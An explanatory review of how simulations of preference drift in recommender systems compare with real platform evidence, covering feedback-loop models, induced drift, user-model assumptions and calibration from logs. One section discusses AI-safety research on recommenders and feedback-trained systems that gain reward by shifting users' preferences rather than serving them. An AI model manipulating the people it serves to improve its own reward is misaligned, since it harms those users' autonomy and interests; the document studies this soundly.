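# How well simulations of preference drift in recommender systems match evidence from real platforms

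## What do drift simulations claim, and what would it mean for them to be right?

A recommender is an algorithm that selects and orders the items a platform shows each user, such as the videos on a home page, the posts in a feed or the products under "you might also like". It works from records of what people clicked, watched, played or bought. Preference drift is any change in a user's preferences over time, whatever the cause. Researchers have long asked whether recommenders are one of its many causes.

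The question is hard to settle on a working platform. Companies own the data and seldom let outsiders experiment, and the drift in question may take months or years. Much of the research therefore uses simulated users, which are programs that stand in for people. The researcher specifies how a simulated user chooses and how its tastes respond, connects it to a recommender, and runs the two together for hundreds or thousands of rounds. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) sorted 144 articles into simulation studies and studies of real users. They note that simulations let a researcher vary one setting at a time, but warn that their strong assumptions may not match real-world dynamics. This is a concern about external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the setting of the original study.

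### The loop

Drift simulations share a four-step cycle. The recommender shows some items. A choice model determines which ones the simulated user picks, based on the user's current preferences. An update rule then changes those preferences in response to what the user saw or consumed. Finally, the recommender retrains on the picks, so the next round starts with a different list and slightly different preferences.

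Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, built a version small enough to write out in full. A number $\mu_t(a)$ stands for the user's interest in item $a$ at time $t$. The recommender shows five items, and the user clicks each one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu_t(a)})$, so that an interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click and an interest of 1 gives 73%. Then the interest moves:

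$$\mu_{t+1}(a) = \mu_t(a) + \delta(a) \text{ after a click}, \qquad \mu_{t+1}(a) = \mu_t(a) - \delta(a) \text{ otherwise.}$$

Each item has its own $\delta$, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. A negative value means the user tires of the item with each click. For an item near the top of the range, about 100 more clicks than refusals raise the user's interest from 0 to 1. When $\delta$ is positive, each click makes the user more likely to click the item again and the recommender more likely to show it again. Under four of the five recommenders that Jiang and colleagues tried, the items served and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. The exception was a recommender that picked items at random.

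Other simulations change one step or another. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes a loop that starts from a real dataset. The simulated user picks from the recommended list with some fixed probability and otherwise chooses independently of it. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt retrain their recommenders in each of 90 rounds but leave out the update rule, assuming that users' preferences never change.

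### Four things that can change

That last design makes sense only if what people do and what they want are different things. Much confusion in this area comes from treating them as the same. Four quantities need separate names. Exposure is what a user is shown. Consumption is what the user clicks, watches, plays or buys. Preference is what the user would choose from a fixed menu. An attitude is a belief or opinion that a survey can measure, such as a view on a policy.

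If a video site starts showing a viewer more cookery, but she scrolls past the extra videos and watches what she always watched, only her exposure has changed. If she watches more cookery simply because there is more of it on the page, her consumption has changed too. But if she would still pick the football video when offered the same ten videos as last year, her preferences have not changed. Consumption can also change when exposure doesn't, since she may watch twice as much from the same page during a week off work.

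Her preference can also change without changing her viewing history. She may come to love cookery, so that she would now choose it from those same ten videos, while the site still shows her no cookery videos. A video of the kind she usually watches may also change her attitude, for example by convincing her that gas hobs are bad for children's lungs, without changing what she likes to watch.

Platforms record exposure and consumption directly, but researchers need surveys to measure attitudes. Researchers can't observe preference, so they infer it from choices, and the inference goes wrong if the options offered to users changed at the same time.

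The simulations differ in whether they let users' preferences change. Jiang and colleagues deliberately separate two effects, using "filter bubble" for narrowed exposure and "echo chamber" for an interest that repeated exposure strengthens or weakens. Chaney and colleagues hold preferences fixed, so their results can only show changes in consumption. They find that users' consumption grows more alike, and more so with repeated retraining, without a matching gain in how much the users benefit.

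The toy news site in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is a more awkward case. A user's interest in a topic always rises when the recommender puts an article on that topic in the top position. Krueger and colleagues justify this rule by the illusory truth effect, the finding that people rate a fake news story as more accurate if they have seen it before. But that finding is about perceived accuracy, and they use the word "presumably" when they extend it to interest in the topic. The model can also produce what looks like preference drift when no individual has changed, because users who dislike the top article become less likely to return. If moderates leave the site, the average reader becomes more extreme even though each reader's tastes have stayed the same.

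### Induced drift needs a comparison

Even if the cookery viewer's preference really has changed, the recommender may have played no part in the change. Her preference may have changed because she moved into her first flat. Krueger and colleagues make the same distinction with a program that predicts car crashes. If its designers trained it on summer data, snow will change the roads it has to deal with, but the program did not cause the snow.

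Induced drift is the part of preference drift that the recommender causes, measured against a stated alternative recommender. If $u_H^{\pi}$ is a user's preferences at a later time $H$ after using recommender $\pi$, and $u_H^{\pi'}$ is what the same user's preferences would have been at that time with recommender $\pi'$, then the induced drift of $\pi$ is the difference between the two. The definition doesn't use the distance from the user's starting preferences, $u_0$.

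Simulations need to compare a recommender with an alternative because a user always sees something. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, interests move toward extremes even when the recommender picks items at random, though much more slowly. So if a simulation tests only one recommender, a large movement from the starting point doesn't show what effect that recommender had.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a random recommender as their baseline and call the drift under it "natural". A company would never run a random feed and would more likely compare a new algorithm with last year's or with a chronological feed. A random recommender isn't neutral either, since in their simulation it moved users toward the opposite end of the scale from where the other recommenders moved them. The same algorithm can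 therefore have a large induced drift against one baseline and a small one against another, so a drift figure means little unless its baseline is stated.

The great attraction of a simulation is that it can rerun the same user from the same start under different conditions, whereas a real person lives through only one history. On a real platform, the nearest equivalent is a field experiment, which randomly assigns real users to different conditions and compares the groups. Even then, the groups are not fully independent, as Pappalardo and colleagues point out, because people in one group react to the choices of people in the other.

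### Myopic and non-myopic recommenders

A myopic recommender maximises the response to the next recommendation only. For example, it might always fill an "up next" slot with the video the viewer is most likely to click right now. A non-myopic recommender maximises total response over a long run of recommendations, often using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward. A non-myopic music service might play a slightly less catchy song tonight because listeners who get to know that band keep their subscriptions longer. The non-myopic system maximises $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the response at time $t$ and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to future responses. When $\gamma = 0$, only the first term remains and the system is myopic.

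Some tastes are easier to serve than others, so a system that counts future clicks can gain by moving users toward the easier ones. A myopic system gains nothing from this because any benefit comes later. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a simulation in which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm found a policy that shifted its simulated users' content preferences.

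A recommender with no incentive to change people can still change them, however. Jiang and colleagues compare five simulated recommenders. The one that produces the fastest drift serves the five items with the highest $\delta$, those on which the user's interest grows fastest, and so collects the most clicks in the long run. The second-fastest drift comes from a myopic recommender, which is given the user's exact current interests and serves the five items that rank highest.

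Carroll and colleagues also found more drift under a non-myopic recommender than a myopic one, using a different model. They scored the items users picked under each recommender twice, first by the users' preferences at the time and then by the preferences those users would have had under the random recommender. The scores were 7.49 and −1.09 for the non-myopic system, a gap of about 8.6, and 5.71 and 2.01 for the myopic one, a gap of 3.7. By this measure, the myopic system still induced substantial drift, but less than half as much as the non-myopic one. They designed the setting so that a non-myopic system would benefit from shifting users' preferences, and they say that not every real setting will have that property.

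It's also harder to build a myopic system than the definition suggests. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 myopic news recommenders side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each recommender was trained only on immediate results, but this selection could favor those whose earlier recommendations had improved their later results. Users' interests drifted faster and further with the selection than without it.

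These simulations bear on a dispute in AI safety, where researchers worry about systems that score well by changing people instead of serving them. Krueger and colleagues extend the worry to any AI system that learns from human feedback, since it could earn better feedback by changing what people want. One proposed safeguard is to keep the system myopic, but Carroll and colleagues cite three simulation studies, including those of Jiang and Chaney, as evidence that even myopic systems can influence users "in systematically undesirable ways". They grant that the extent of this influence in practice has not yet been measured.

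Those citations are weaker evidence about preference change than they seem. The simulated users in Chaney and colleagues' study kept the same preferences throughout. Interests did change in Jiang and colleagues' study, but only under a rule that made them respond to clicks.

### Three uses of a simulation

Whether that objection is fatal depends on the simulation's purpose. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two famous models built for quite different purposes. It also criticises the field for using set-ups so varied that results are hard to combine.

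The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of household on a grid and let each one move if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. The grid sorted itself into separate blocks even when households were content with about a third of their neighbours being like them. Hardly anything in the model resembles a real city, but that simplicity helps it show that a mechanism is possible: mild individual preferences can be enough to produce strong segregation. A claim of this sort needs no platform data. It needs a comparison with the mechanism switched on and off and everything else equal, and a conclusion that isn't already assumed. Schelling didn't assume his conclusion, since no household on the grid wanted segregation. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that interests drift in their simulated news site "by construction", so their finding is that a change in the training method increased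 the drift.

A claim about the direction of an effect needs more support. *Multiversal Simulacra* (Ekstrand, 2021) treats each simulation as one possible world and suggests rerunning it under other plausible assumptions. A result deserves some trust if it holds up, but is highly tentative if modest adjustments change it. Ekstrand was writing about the measures researchers use to score recommenders, but the same reasoning applies to drift. In Jiang and colleagues' analysis, for example, the effect of mixing in some random recommendations depends on how the recommender gets its picture of the user. Random recommendations usually slow drift if that picture is given in advance, but they can speed it up if the recommender has to learn the picture, because they help it find the items that hook people fastest.

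Models can agree on the direction of drift and still be wrong, since they may all share the same wrong rule for how preferences update. Testing the direction on real people requires randomly assigning them to two different recommenders and afterwards offering both groups the same choices. Comparing what the groups watch while their feeds still differ would only measure consumption, not preference.

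The US Army Corps of Engineers put a model to the most demanding use, predicting quantities, when it built a scale model of San Francisco Bay in the 1950s to study whether to dam parts of the bay for fresh water. The hydraulic model had working tides and a scale of 1:1,000 horizontally and 1:100 vertically. This distortion made the water flow too easily, so the engineers added copper strips to slow it and adjusted the number of strips using measurements from the bay. Setting a model's parameters so that its output matches recorded data is called calibration. The engineers spent two years checking the model before the main study began. The study showed that the dams would not improve the water supply and would do serious ecological damage.

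To predict the size of induced drift, a simulation would likewise need an update rule derived from measurements, and its forecasts would have to match what happened when a platform changed its recommender, in data that the modellers had not used for fitting. The engineers could measure the tide with a gauge, whereas preferences have to be inferred. They could also rely on the same physics applying after a dam was built, but no comparable law predicts how a person's tastes will respond to a recommender that nobody has yet deployed. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a click moves an interest by at most 0.01 on a scale that has not been calibrated against measurements of real people, and nothing establishes whether its 5,000 rounds represent a week or a decade.

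## How much do the results depend on how the simulated user is built?

The step of 0.01 in Jiang and colleagues' model is one of many settings researchers have to choose with little evidence. They also have to set a simulated user's starting preferences and choice model, but the update rule is the hardest part to check because researchers can't directly observe preferences changing.

### One recommender, three amounts of drift

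Suppose a user prefers topic A with weight 0.60, on a scale where 0 means she never wants it and 1 means she wants nothing else. A recommender serves her only A, and she consumes only A, for 100 rounds. One simple update rule closes a fixed fraction $r$ of the gap between her current weight and 1:

$$p' = p + r(1-p)$$

With $r = 0.01$, the first round raises her weight from 0.600 to 0.604. The steps get smaller as her weight approaches 1, and after $n$ rounds it is $1 - 0.4(1-r)^n$. After 100 rounds her weight is about 0.85, compared with only 0.64 if $r = 0.001$.

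Now add a pull back to her starting taste, with strength 0.05:

$$p' = p + r(1-p) - 0.05(p - 0.60)$$

With $r = 0.01$ again, the two forces balance when $0.01(1-p) = 0.05(p-0.60)$, which gives a weight of about 0.67. Her weight completes more than 90% of the move to 0.67 in the first 40 rounds, and showing her more of topic A after that hardly changes it.

The recommender is the same in all three cases. To turn these figures into induced drift, we can compare it with a recommender that serves A in 60% of rounds, where the other topics pull her weight toward 0 by the same rule. With that alternative, her average weight stays at 0.60 in all three cases, so the induced drift of the A-only recommender is about 0.25, 0.04 or 0.07, depending on which rule the researcher wrote.

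The gap between the first two figures is partly due to the length of the simulation, since a user with $r = 0.001$ also reaches 0.85 after 1,000 rounds. The pull back has a more lasting effect, because it keeps the user from passing 0.67 however long the simulation runs. A short experiment could easily miss this effect. After five rounds with $r = 0.01$, the user with the pull is at 0.618 and the user without it is at 0.620.

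Jiang and colleagues worked out what happens under any rule of the form $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$. Interest settles at $-b/k$ if $k$ is between −2 and 0, and grows exponentially if $k$ is positive. In the examples above, $k$ is −0.001, −0.01 or −0.06. They used a different rule, with random clicks, for their own simulation, and had already proved that it sends interest in any endlessly repeated item to an extreme. The simulation could therefore only measure how fast interest reached an extreme under each recommender.

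### What psychology offers

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead basing update rules on effects that psychologists have measured. In its example, Alice dislikes sport but keeps getting sports content. The mere-exposure effect, by which people come to like what they see often, predicts that she will warm to it. The paper's formula for this effect moves her tastes a fixed fraction of the way toward each item shown, as the first rule above does. Hedonic adaptation, the tendency of satisfaction to return to a baseline, predicts that she will go back to disliking sport, much as the pull back does. Under operant conditioning, she moves toward content that turns out better than she expected and away from content that turns out worse, so her liking for sport could rise or fall.

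Laboratory experiments suggest a wide range of values for $r$. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products and rated how attractive the products' proportions were. Each extra exposure raised the rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In the example above, these effects correspond very roughly to $r$ values of about 0.08 and 0.01. With $r$ at 0.08, the user would want almost nothing but A after a hundred rounds.

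Other experiments found the opposite effect. Listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it. None of these results show how a year of video recommendations affects preferences, and Curmei and colleagues don't claim that their formulas would fit platform data.

Their formulas also treat exposure and consumption as the same thing, which obscures the choice of how a user responds to an item she sees but doesn't click. In the toy news site described earlier, seeing a topic at the top of the page is enough to raise a user's interest in it. In Jiang and colleagues' model, seeing an item without clicking it usually lowers her interest. A user who scrolls past every cookery video would therefore become more interested in cookery under the first rule and usually less interested under the second.

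Some researchers learn an update rule from platform records or have a language model play the user, instead of writing a rule themselves. In *SimUSER* (2025), viewers played by a language model gave higher ratings to film genres that a recommender had shown them too often.

### How much the user goes along

The choice model determines how much of a recommender's output ends up in the user's history. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, each user multiplies the value she expects from an item by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is the item's place in the list, and picks the item with the highest result. She therefore picks the tenth item over the first only if she expects about six times as much value from it.

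*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) starts from a million real ratings by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site run by researchers. Its simulated users accept films with a probability that depends only on the film's place in the list, so someone who would hate the second film is as likely to accept it as someone who would love it.

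*Algorithmic Drift* (Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues, 2024) makes the simulated user's compliance adjustable. A setting called resistance, $\gamma$, is the probability that the user ignores the recommended list and picks from the whole catalogue. She then nearly always follows her own taste, but another setting, randomness, makes an occasional pick arbitrary, as if a friend had suggested it. When she picks from the list, a setting called inertia, $\delta$, is the probability that she follows the recommender's scores rather than her own taste.

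Coppolillo and colleagues tried this on 2,000 synthetic users and a catalogue divided equally between "harmful" and "neutral" items. As they expected, drift was greatest with no resistance and full inertia. At that setting the user's taste has no influence on her picks, so the result describes where the recommender's scores lead. Even the most independent users in the test had a resistance of 0.1 and an inertia of 0.5, which means they took 90% of their picks from the list and followed the recommender's scores in 45% of all their picks. The study used no platform data, so it can't show whether real people are anywhere near that compliant.

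The results also depended on the starting population. When 90% of users had mixed histories, the recommender moved users at both extremes toward the other kind of content. With equal numbers of mostly-neutral, mixed and mostly-harmful users, the effect almost disappeared. The recommender suggests what similar users have consumed, so it needs users with mixed histories to link the two extremes. The same algorithm could therefore produce very different amounts of drift with different audiences.

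The simulated users' consumption drifts while their underlying tastes stay fixed throughout the simulation, even though the framework's stated subject is user preferences.

### Checking choice models against real histories

Few researchers compare their choice model with what people really did. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested 14 choice models with five recommenders, using 2,461 MovieLens users who had rated films in each year from 2008 to 2010. They gave the simulation each person's history up to the end of 2008, ran it for 24 rounds of 30 days each, and compared the simulated histories with the real ones.

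No single choice model suited every user. With ItemKNN, a recommender that suggests items similar to those in a user's history, the most successful model gave the closest genre match for only 25.8% of users. Ungruh and colleagues therefore built a "mosaic" that gives each user the model that fitted them best. The mosaic helped only slightly, raising the average genre match with one recommender from 0.873 to 0.878, where 1 is a perfect match. Even that gain may be overstated, because they chose each user's model using the same two years of data on which they then scored it.

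The genre score also seems to favour models that add few films. Under the winning model, the user accepts the film in place $n$ with probability $e^{-1.4n}$. Taken as written, this adds about one film every three months, whereas the real users rated about two a month. A simulated history that starts as a copy of the real one and barely grows will keep resembling it. The version with the worst average genre match under ItemKNN adds more than three films a month by the same arithmetic, yet it was the best at matching the particular films that people went on to rate. It did so in only 3.4% of rounds, but a low figure was to be expected with nearly 14,000 films to choose from. The study is good evidence that the choice model affects the results, but much weaker evidence that any of the 14 is realistic.

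### Four early studies that don't line up

Four simulation studies published between 2018 and 2020 reached conclusions about narrowing that seem to conflict. Chaney and colleagues and Mansoury and colleagues attributed it to the feedback loop between users and the recommender. Jiang and colleagues attributed it to how users respond, and concluded that the recommender only speeds it up or slows it down. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, found that users narrow their consumption even without recommendations, which partly prevent the narrowing.

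The simulated users in Aridor and colleagues' model don't know how much they will enjoy a film until they watch it, but they learn something about similar films from each one they watch. In an example with four films arranged in a ring, a user gets a value of 0.5 from the first film she watches. With a similarity setting of 0.5, she then expects 0.25 from the films on either side and 0.125 from the one opposite, so she stays close to what she knows. If she had disliked the first film, she would try the one opposite if she didn't mind risk. A cautious enough user would still choose a film next to the first, because she has a better idea of what she will get. The recommender shows users how much people in general value each film, which leads each user to watch a wider range of films but makes different users' choices more alike.

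In this model, how much she would enjoy each film never changes, but what she would choose from a fixed menu changes because she has learned something. By the menu definition, her preferences have drifted, though most people would say she has found out what she likes.

| Study | What changes in the user | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Consumption only | Overlap between pairs of users, relative to an ideal recommender | Repeated retraining makes users overlap more than they would under the ideal |
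| Jiang and colleagues | Interest in each item | Distance between a user's current and starting interests | Interests go to extremes, at a speed that depends on the recommender |
| Mansoury and colleagues | The recorded profile only | Change in each profile's genre mix, and the gap between men's and women's | Profiles move away from where they began, and men's and women's converge |
| Aridor and colleagues | Beliefs about films not yet watched | Distance between one choice and the next, and overlap between users | Recommendations broaden each user's consumption but make users more alike |

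Winecoff and colleagues warn against using user psychology to explain the disagreement, because the studies differ in too many other ways, including what counts as an item, how the recommender works and what the researchers measured. The two studies that blame users are also the two that model their psychology. The findings agree where the measures match. Aridor and colleagues also calculated the overlap between users and, like Chaney and colleagues, found that recommendation increased it. Testing whether the simulated users explain the rest of the disagreement would require running Aridor's users with Chaney's recommenders and scoring the results with both studies' measures.

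Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same data if they use different measures. Suppose one viewer watches ten westerns and another watches ten musicals, and a recommender then gets both to watch the same five westerns and five musicals. A researcher who measures the variety in each person's viewing could report that the recommender had broken both viewers out of their filter bubbles, while one who measures the overlap between viewers could report that it had made their viewing identical.

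*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) separately measures how much users' average genres differ from one another and how widely each user's own consumption ranges. It defines the filter bubble as the first measure divided by the second. In the simulation, ordinary recommenders weakened the filter bubble by this definition because they brought users' average genres closer together, even though the range of each user's consumption changed little.

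In Mansoury and colleagues' study, women had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, and their simulated profiles moved further from their starting point than men's did. Mansoury and colleagues state that only the system's record of users' preferences changed, and the simulated users had no tastes of their own, so the result doesn't show a minority losing its tastes to the majority.

The results can also differ depending on whether a study compares acceptance rates or tracks change over time. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated shoppers and music listeners who accepted more recommendations tended to end up with more varied consumption than those who accepted fewer. But at any fixed acceptance rate, variety fell as the simulation went on, and the paper calls the apparent gain "illusory".

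That seems too strong, because the simulated users may have been narrowing by themselves. When they choose independently, 40% of their options are items popular with everyone and another 40% are items they have already consumed often. The comparison between high and low acceptance therefore comes closer to measuring the recommender's effect than the trend over time does. Aridor and colleagues' users also narrowed over time, but less when they had recommendations.

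### A one-line change

The choice of measure can also reverse the result of a single simulation. Winecoff and colleagues spent months reproducing Chaney and colleagues' work and found that the main comparison depended on one line of code among hundreds.

Chaney and colleagues pair each user with the most similar other user and calculate the Jaccard index of the two histories, which is the number of items both users have consumed divided by the number either has consumed. If each has consumed ten items and they share five, the index is 5/15, or one third. The researchers then subtract the index the same two users would have under an ideal recommender, which knows everyone's true tastes.

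To decide which users were most similar, Chaney and colleagues used the recommender's own estimate of each user's preferences, which changes every time it retrains. Winecoff and colleagues at first assumed that the pairing used true preferences, which stay fixed, and wrote their code that way. With Chaney's pairing, the recommenders all made users more alike than the ideal one did. With true preferences, two standard methods made users less alike than the ideal one did: matrix factorisation, which looks for hidden patterns in who consumed what, and content filtering, which matches users to item descriptions. The ideal recommender also made users far more alike than random recommendations did.

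A likely reason is that each way of pairing users favours one side of the comparison. A recommender gives similar lists to users it estimates to be similar, so their lists will overlap a lot under that recommender, and less under an ideal one if the estimate was wrong. Users who actually share tastes will have the most overlap under the ideal recommender, because it gives both of them what they want. Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable, but the two measure different things. Anyone worried about people losing their individuality would probably want pairs that don't depend on the algorithm being tested.

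One of Chaney and colleagues' findings does not have this problem. They also paired users at random, which requires no estimate of similarity. Every recommender except the random one still made the paired users more alike than the ideal recommender did. Recommending the most popular items had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest. The evidence that recommenders make a whole simulated population more uniform is therefore stronger than the evidence about pairs of similar users.

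### What a simple model can isolate

Schelling's grid is an example of how a simple model can isolate a cause, and Winecoff and colleagues defend other simple simulations for the same reason. Adding realistic detail can make it harder to tell which part of the model produced the result. By this standard, Chaney and colleagues were right to keep their users' preferences constant, even though real preferences change.

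The simulated users' histories converge even though their preferences are fixed, so a platform can't conclude from converging histories that its users' preferences have converged too. This holds however unrealistic the simulated users are, because one example is enough to show that histories can converge without preferences converging.

Their test of retraining is less well controlled. The extra overlap between similar users faded when the recommender was trained once and persisted when it was retrained every round. But the train-once simulations had 50 rounds without a trained recommender and the others had only ten, so retraining wasn't the only difference between them.

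Even a well-controlled comparison depends on the user model that both sides share. If Jiang and colleagues' model pulled users back toward their starting tastes, interests would settle instead of going to extremes, and the five recommenders would have to be ranked by where interests settled rather than how fast they changed. The order might stay the same, but the original simulation can't establish that. It gives even less support to claims about the size of an effect, as the range from 0.04 to 0.25 in the worked example illustrates.

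As an easy check for bad update rules, Curmei and colleagues suggest running a model under many conditions and distrusting it if the user ends up consuming a single type of content almost all the time, since real people seldom do. The rule without a pull back fails this check if its user keeps consuming only A and picks topics in proportion to her preferences, because with $r = 0.01$ her weight on A passes 0.99 within 400 rounds. The version that settles at 0.67 passes, but a version that settled at 0.62 or 0.80 would pass too.

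## Can platform logs show a simulator how preferences move?

Platform logs record the choices of millions of people over months or years. It is hard to tell from them how quickly people's preferences move and where they settle, because a change in what people click can come from a change in their preferences or in what the feed shows them.

### How calibration works

To calibrate a simulator, researchers first choose which statistics it should reproduce, such as each topic's share of clicks or the number of items a user picks per visit. They then adjust the simulator's parameters until its output matches the recorded figures as closely as possible. Finally, they test it on data they held back from the fitting, because a simulator with enough parameters can match almost any record without predicting other data correctly.

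Suppose the statistic is one user's share of clicks on topic A, which rose from 60% to 75% over 100 rounds. The simulator uses the earlier update rule without a pull back, so each round her weight on A closes a fraction $r$ of the gap to 1. Starting from 0.60, her weight reaches 0.75 after 100 rounds if $r$ is about 0.0047. With that value, the simulator predicts that A will get 84% of her clicks after 200 rounds. The researchers can check this prediction if they held back the data from the second 100 rounds.

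### Two explanations for the same clicks

The user may not have changed at all. Suppose her weights are fixed at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and her chance of clicking on a topic is proportional to its weight times the number of its items in the feed. When the feed has equal numbers of each, she clicks A 60% of the time. If the feed moves to two A items for every B item, her share of clicks on A becomes

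$$\frac{0.6 \times 2}{0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1} = \frac{1.2}{1.6} = 0.75.$$

The true value of $r$ is then zero, and the fitted 0.0047 comes entirely from the change in the feed. The held-out data might not reveal the mistake. If the feed keeps shifting toward A and has 3.6 A items for every B item by round 200, a user with fixed preferences will click A 84% of the time, as the simulator predicted. This is quite likely in practice, because a recommender that retrains on clicks will respond to more clicks on A by showing more of A.

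It's also possible that the feed stayed the same and her weight rose from 0.6 to 0.75. Or both may have changed a little, since a weight of 0.67 and three A items for every two B items also give 75%. Her clicks alone can't distinguish these cases, because they provide one equation with two unknowns, her weight and the mix of items in the feed.

The platform could test these explanations by going back to equal numbers. If only the feed had changed, her clicks on A would drop straight back to 60%, but if her preference had changed, they would stay at 75%. Even a real change in her preference might not be induced drift.

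### What a record of the menu adds

If the log lists everything on the page, the researchers can correct for what the feed offered. She clicked three A items for every B item, but the feed offered two A items for every B item. Her preference for A over B is therefore 3 divided by 2, or 1.5 to 1, which is the original 60%.

This correction depends on the choice model, though. If she instead decides on a topic first and then scrolls until she finds something on it, the number of A items doesn't matter, and the same log implies that her preference rose from 0.6 to 0.75. Both the share-based and the topic-first model fit the recorded menus and clicks perfectly, but only the topic-first model implies that her preference drifted.

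The full menu of options is also hard to record. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compares declared preferences, recommendations and clicks in six months of logs from a mobile news app. For 11,440 clicks, the app had stored a list of articles it recommended to that user that day. Only 11.29% of the clicked articles were on the list, compared with 9.13% expected from the pool of articles recommended to anyone that day. Most clicks came through other parts of the app, and headline sections alone accounted for 65%.

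So a simulator whose users choose only from the recommended list would misrepresent most of this app's clicks. The 11.29% doesn't measure the recommender's share of influence, because the logs don't show whether a user saw the list before clicking and don't cover everything the app displayed.

Declared interests don't fill the gap. The topic a user clicked most was among their declared interests for 77% of users, but the match rate was still 62% when each user was assigned someone else's declared interests. The app also kept only the latest version of each user's profile, so Park could not see whether declared interests had changed.

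The audit also shows that the choice of statistic can mislead. Recommendations were more varied than clicks, but much of the difference in one measure of variety disappeared when Park compared each person's clicks with an equal number of recommended articles. Five clicked articles can't cover as many topics as a list of a hundred can. A simulator fitted to the variety of people's clicks could therefore go wrong just because its users click too often.

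### What random exposure adds

A platform can distinguish the two choice models by randomly splitting users into two groups and showing them different feeds on the same day. The first group sees equal numbers of A and B items, and the second sees twice as many A items as B items. The second group will click A more often than the first under the share-based model, and equally often under the topic-first model. If the platform repeats the test some months later, researchers can estimate how preferences have changed without mistaking a change in the feed for a change in the users.

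The closest public data come from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how, for about two weeks, the app sometimes replaced one video in a user's recommended list with a random one from a pool of 7,583. Users were not told, and the app recorded 12 kinds of response, including likes and viewing time. The published data cover 27,285 users and nearly 1.2 million random insertions, or about 43 per user. They also include some 322 million ordinary recommendations from a month of use.

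Earlier datasets were much less useful for studying individuals. In one, 290 people each rated 16 random items. Another has millions of clicks on items chosen randomly or by an algorithm, but it covers only 80 items and has no user identifiers, so researchers can't follow anyone from one day to the next.

Random insertions give a fairer picture of what a person currently likes, because the recommender didn't pick those videos in response to her earlier clicks. They show less about how her preferences move. Two weeks is a short time, and 43 videos spread over many subjects leave little data on each subject. The release also excludes anyone who saw fewer than ten random videos, which probably removes many light users. Induced drift can't be calculated from the insertions, because they didn't divide people into groups with different recommenders to compare.

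### When the recommender changes

A simulator is most useful for predicting what a new recommender would do, but the logs come from an old one, called the logging policy. Suppose people enjoy up to five cookery videos in a row, then tire of them. If the logging policy never showed more than three in a row, a simulator whose users never tire of the videos can fit the logs perfectly. It will then wrongly predict that a recommender showing ten in a row would do well.

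Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues (2022) note in *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* that popular items are over-represented in historical data, and that researchers who ignore this can get biased parameter estimates.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) examines when the logging policy, meaning how the old recommender chose what to show, affects models that explain clicks by an item's relevance and its position on the page. It has no effect on the estimates if the model can represent people's true click probabilities and the data are enough to determine its parameters. But if the model's errors are related to what the old recommender tended to show, the fitted parameters move away from their true values. A wrong model can be biased even when the logged items were shown completely at random, but the old recommender's choices can amplify that bias.

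No simulated user models a person perfectly, so the second case applies. Variety in the logs helps. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) found in simulation experiments that most of the methods tested produced better rankings when the logging policy included some randomness, because the extra variation made their parameters easier to estimate.

### Learning the update rule from logs

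Most of the simulations described so far use an update rule that a researcher wrote by hand. Carroll and colleagues propose learning the rule from logs instead. They assume that each user has a hidden state $z_t$, which includes her preferences $u_t$ and anything else that affects her later behaviour, such as what she expects the feed to show. At each step the recommender shows a list of items $s_t$, the user picks an item $x_t$, and her hidden state changes depending on the list. The log contains the lists and the picks but not the hidden states.

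They do have to assume a choice model. The probability of picking an item is

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u_t},$$

where $P(s_t = x)$ is the item's share of the list, $x \cdot u_t$ is how well it matches the user's preferences, and $\beta$ sets how consistently she picks what she likes best. This is a general form of the share-based model in the example above. Carroll and colleagues argue that without some such assumption, inferring preferences and learning how they change would be too difficult.

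They then train a neural network on users' histories. The network's output is a probability distribution over a user's next preferences, and the choice model turns this into a prediction of her next pick:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid \text{history}, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\, P(u \mid \text{history}).$$

Training adjusts the network to make the picks in the log as probable as possible. At no point does it receive anyone's true preferences.

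To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the simulation starts with a user's recorded history. The new recommender produces a list, the model simulates her pick, and the simulation adds both to her history as if they had really happened. It repeats this for each step of the forecast, and many runs give a range of possible futures. Because the old recommender may already have changed her preferences, the paper also describes a second network that estimates her original preferences from her later behaviour, so that the simulation can rerun her history from the beginning.

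Ideally, "natural preference shifts" would be the changes in a person who could see everything on offer and fully control how her tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so their baseline uses a random recommender instead. The weakness of this substitute is that if nine-tenths of a catalogue is clickbait, about nine-tenths of a random feed will be too.

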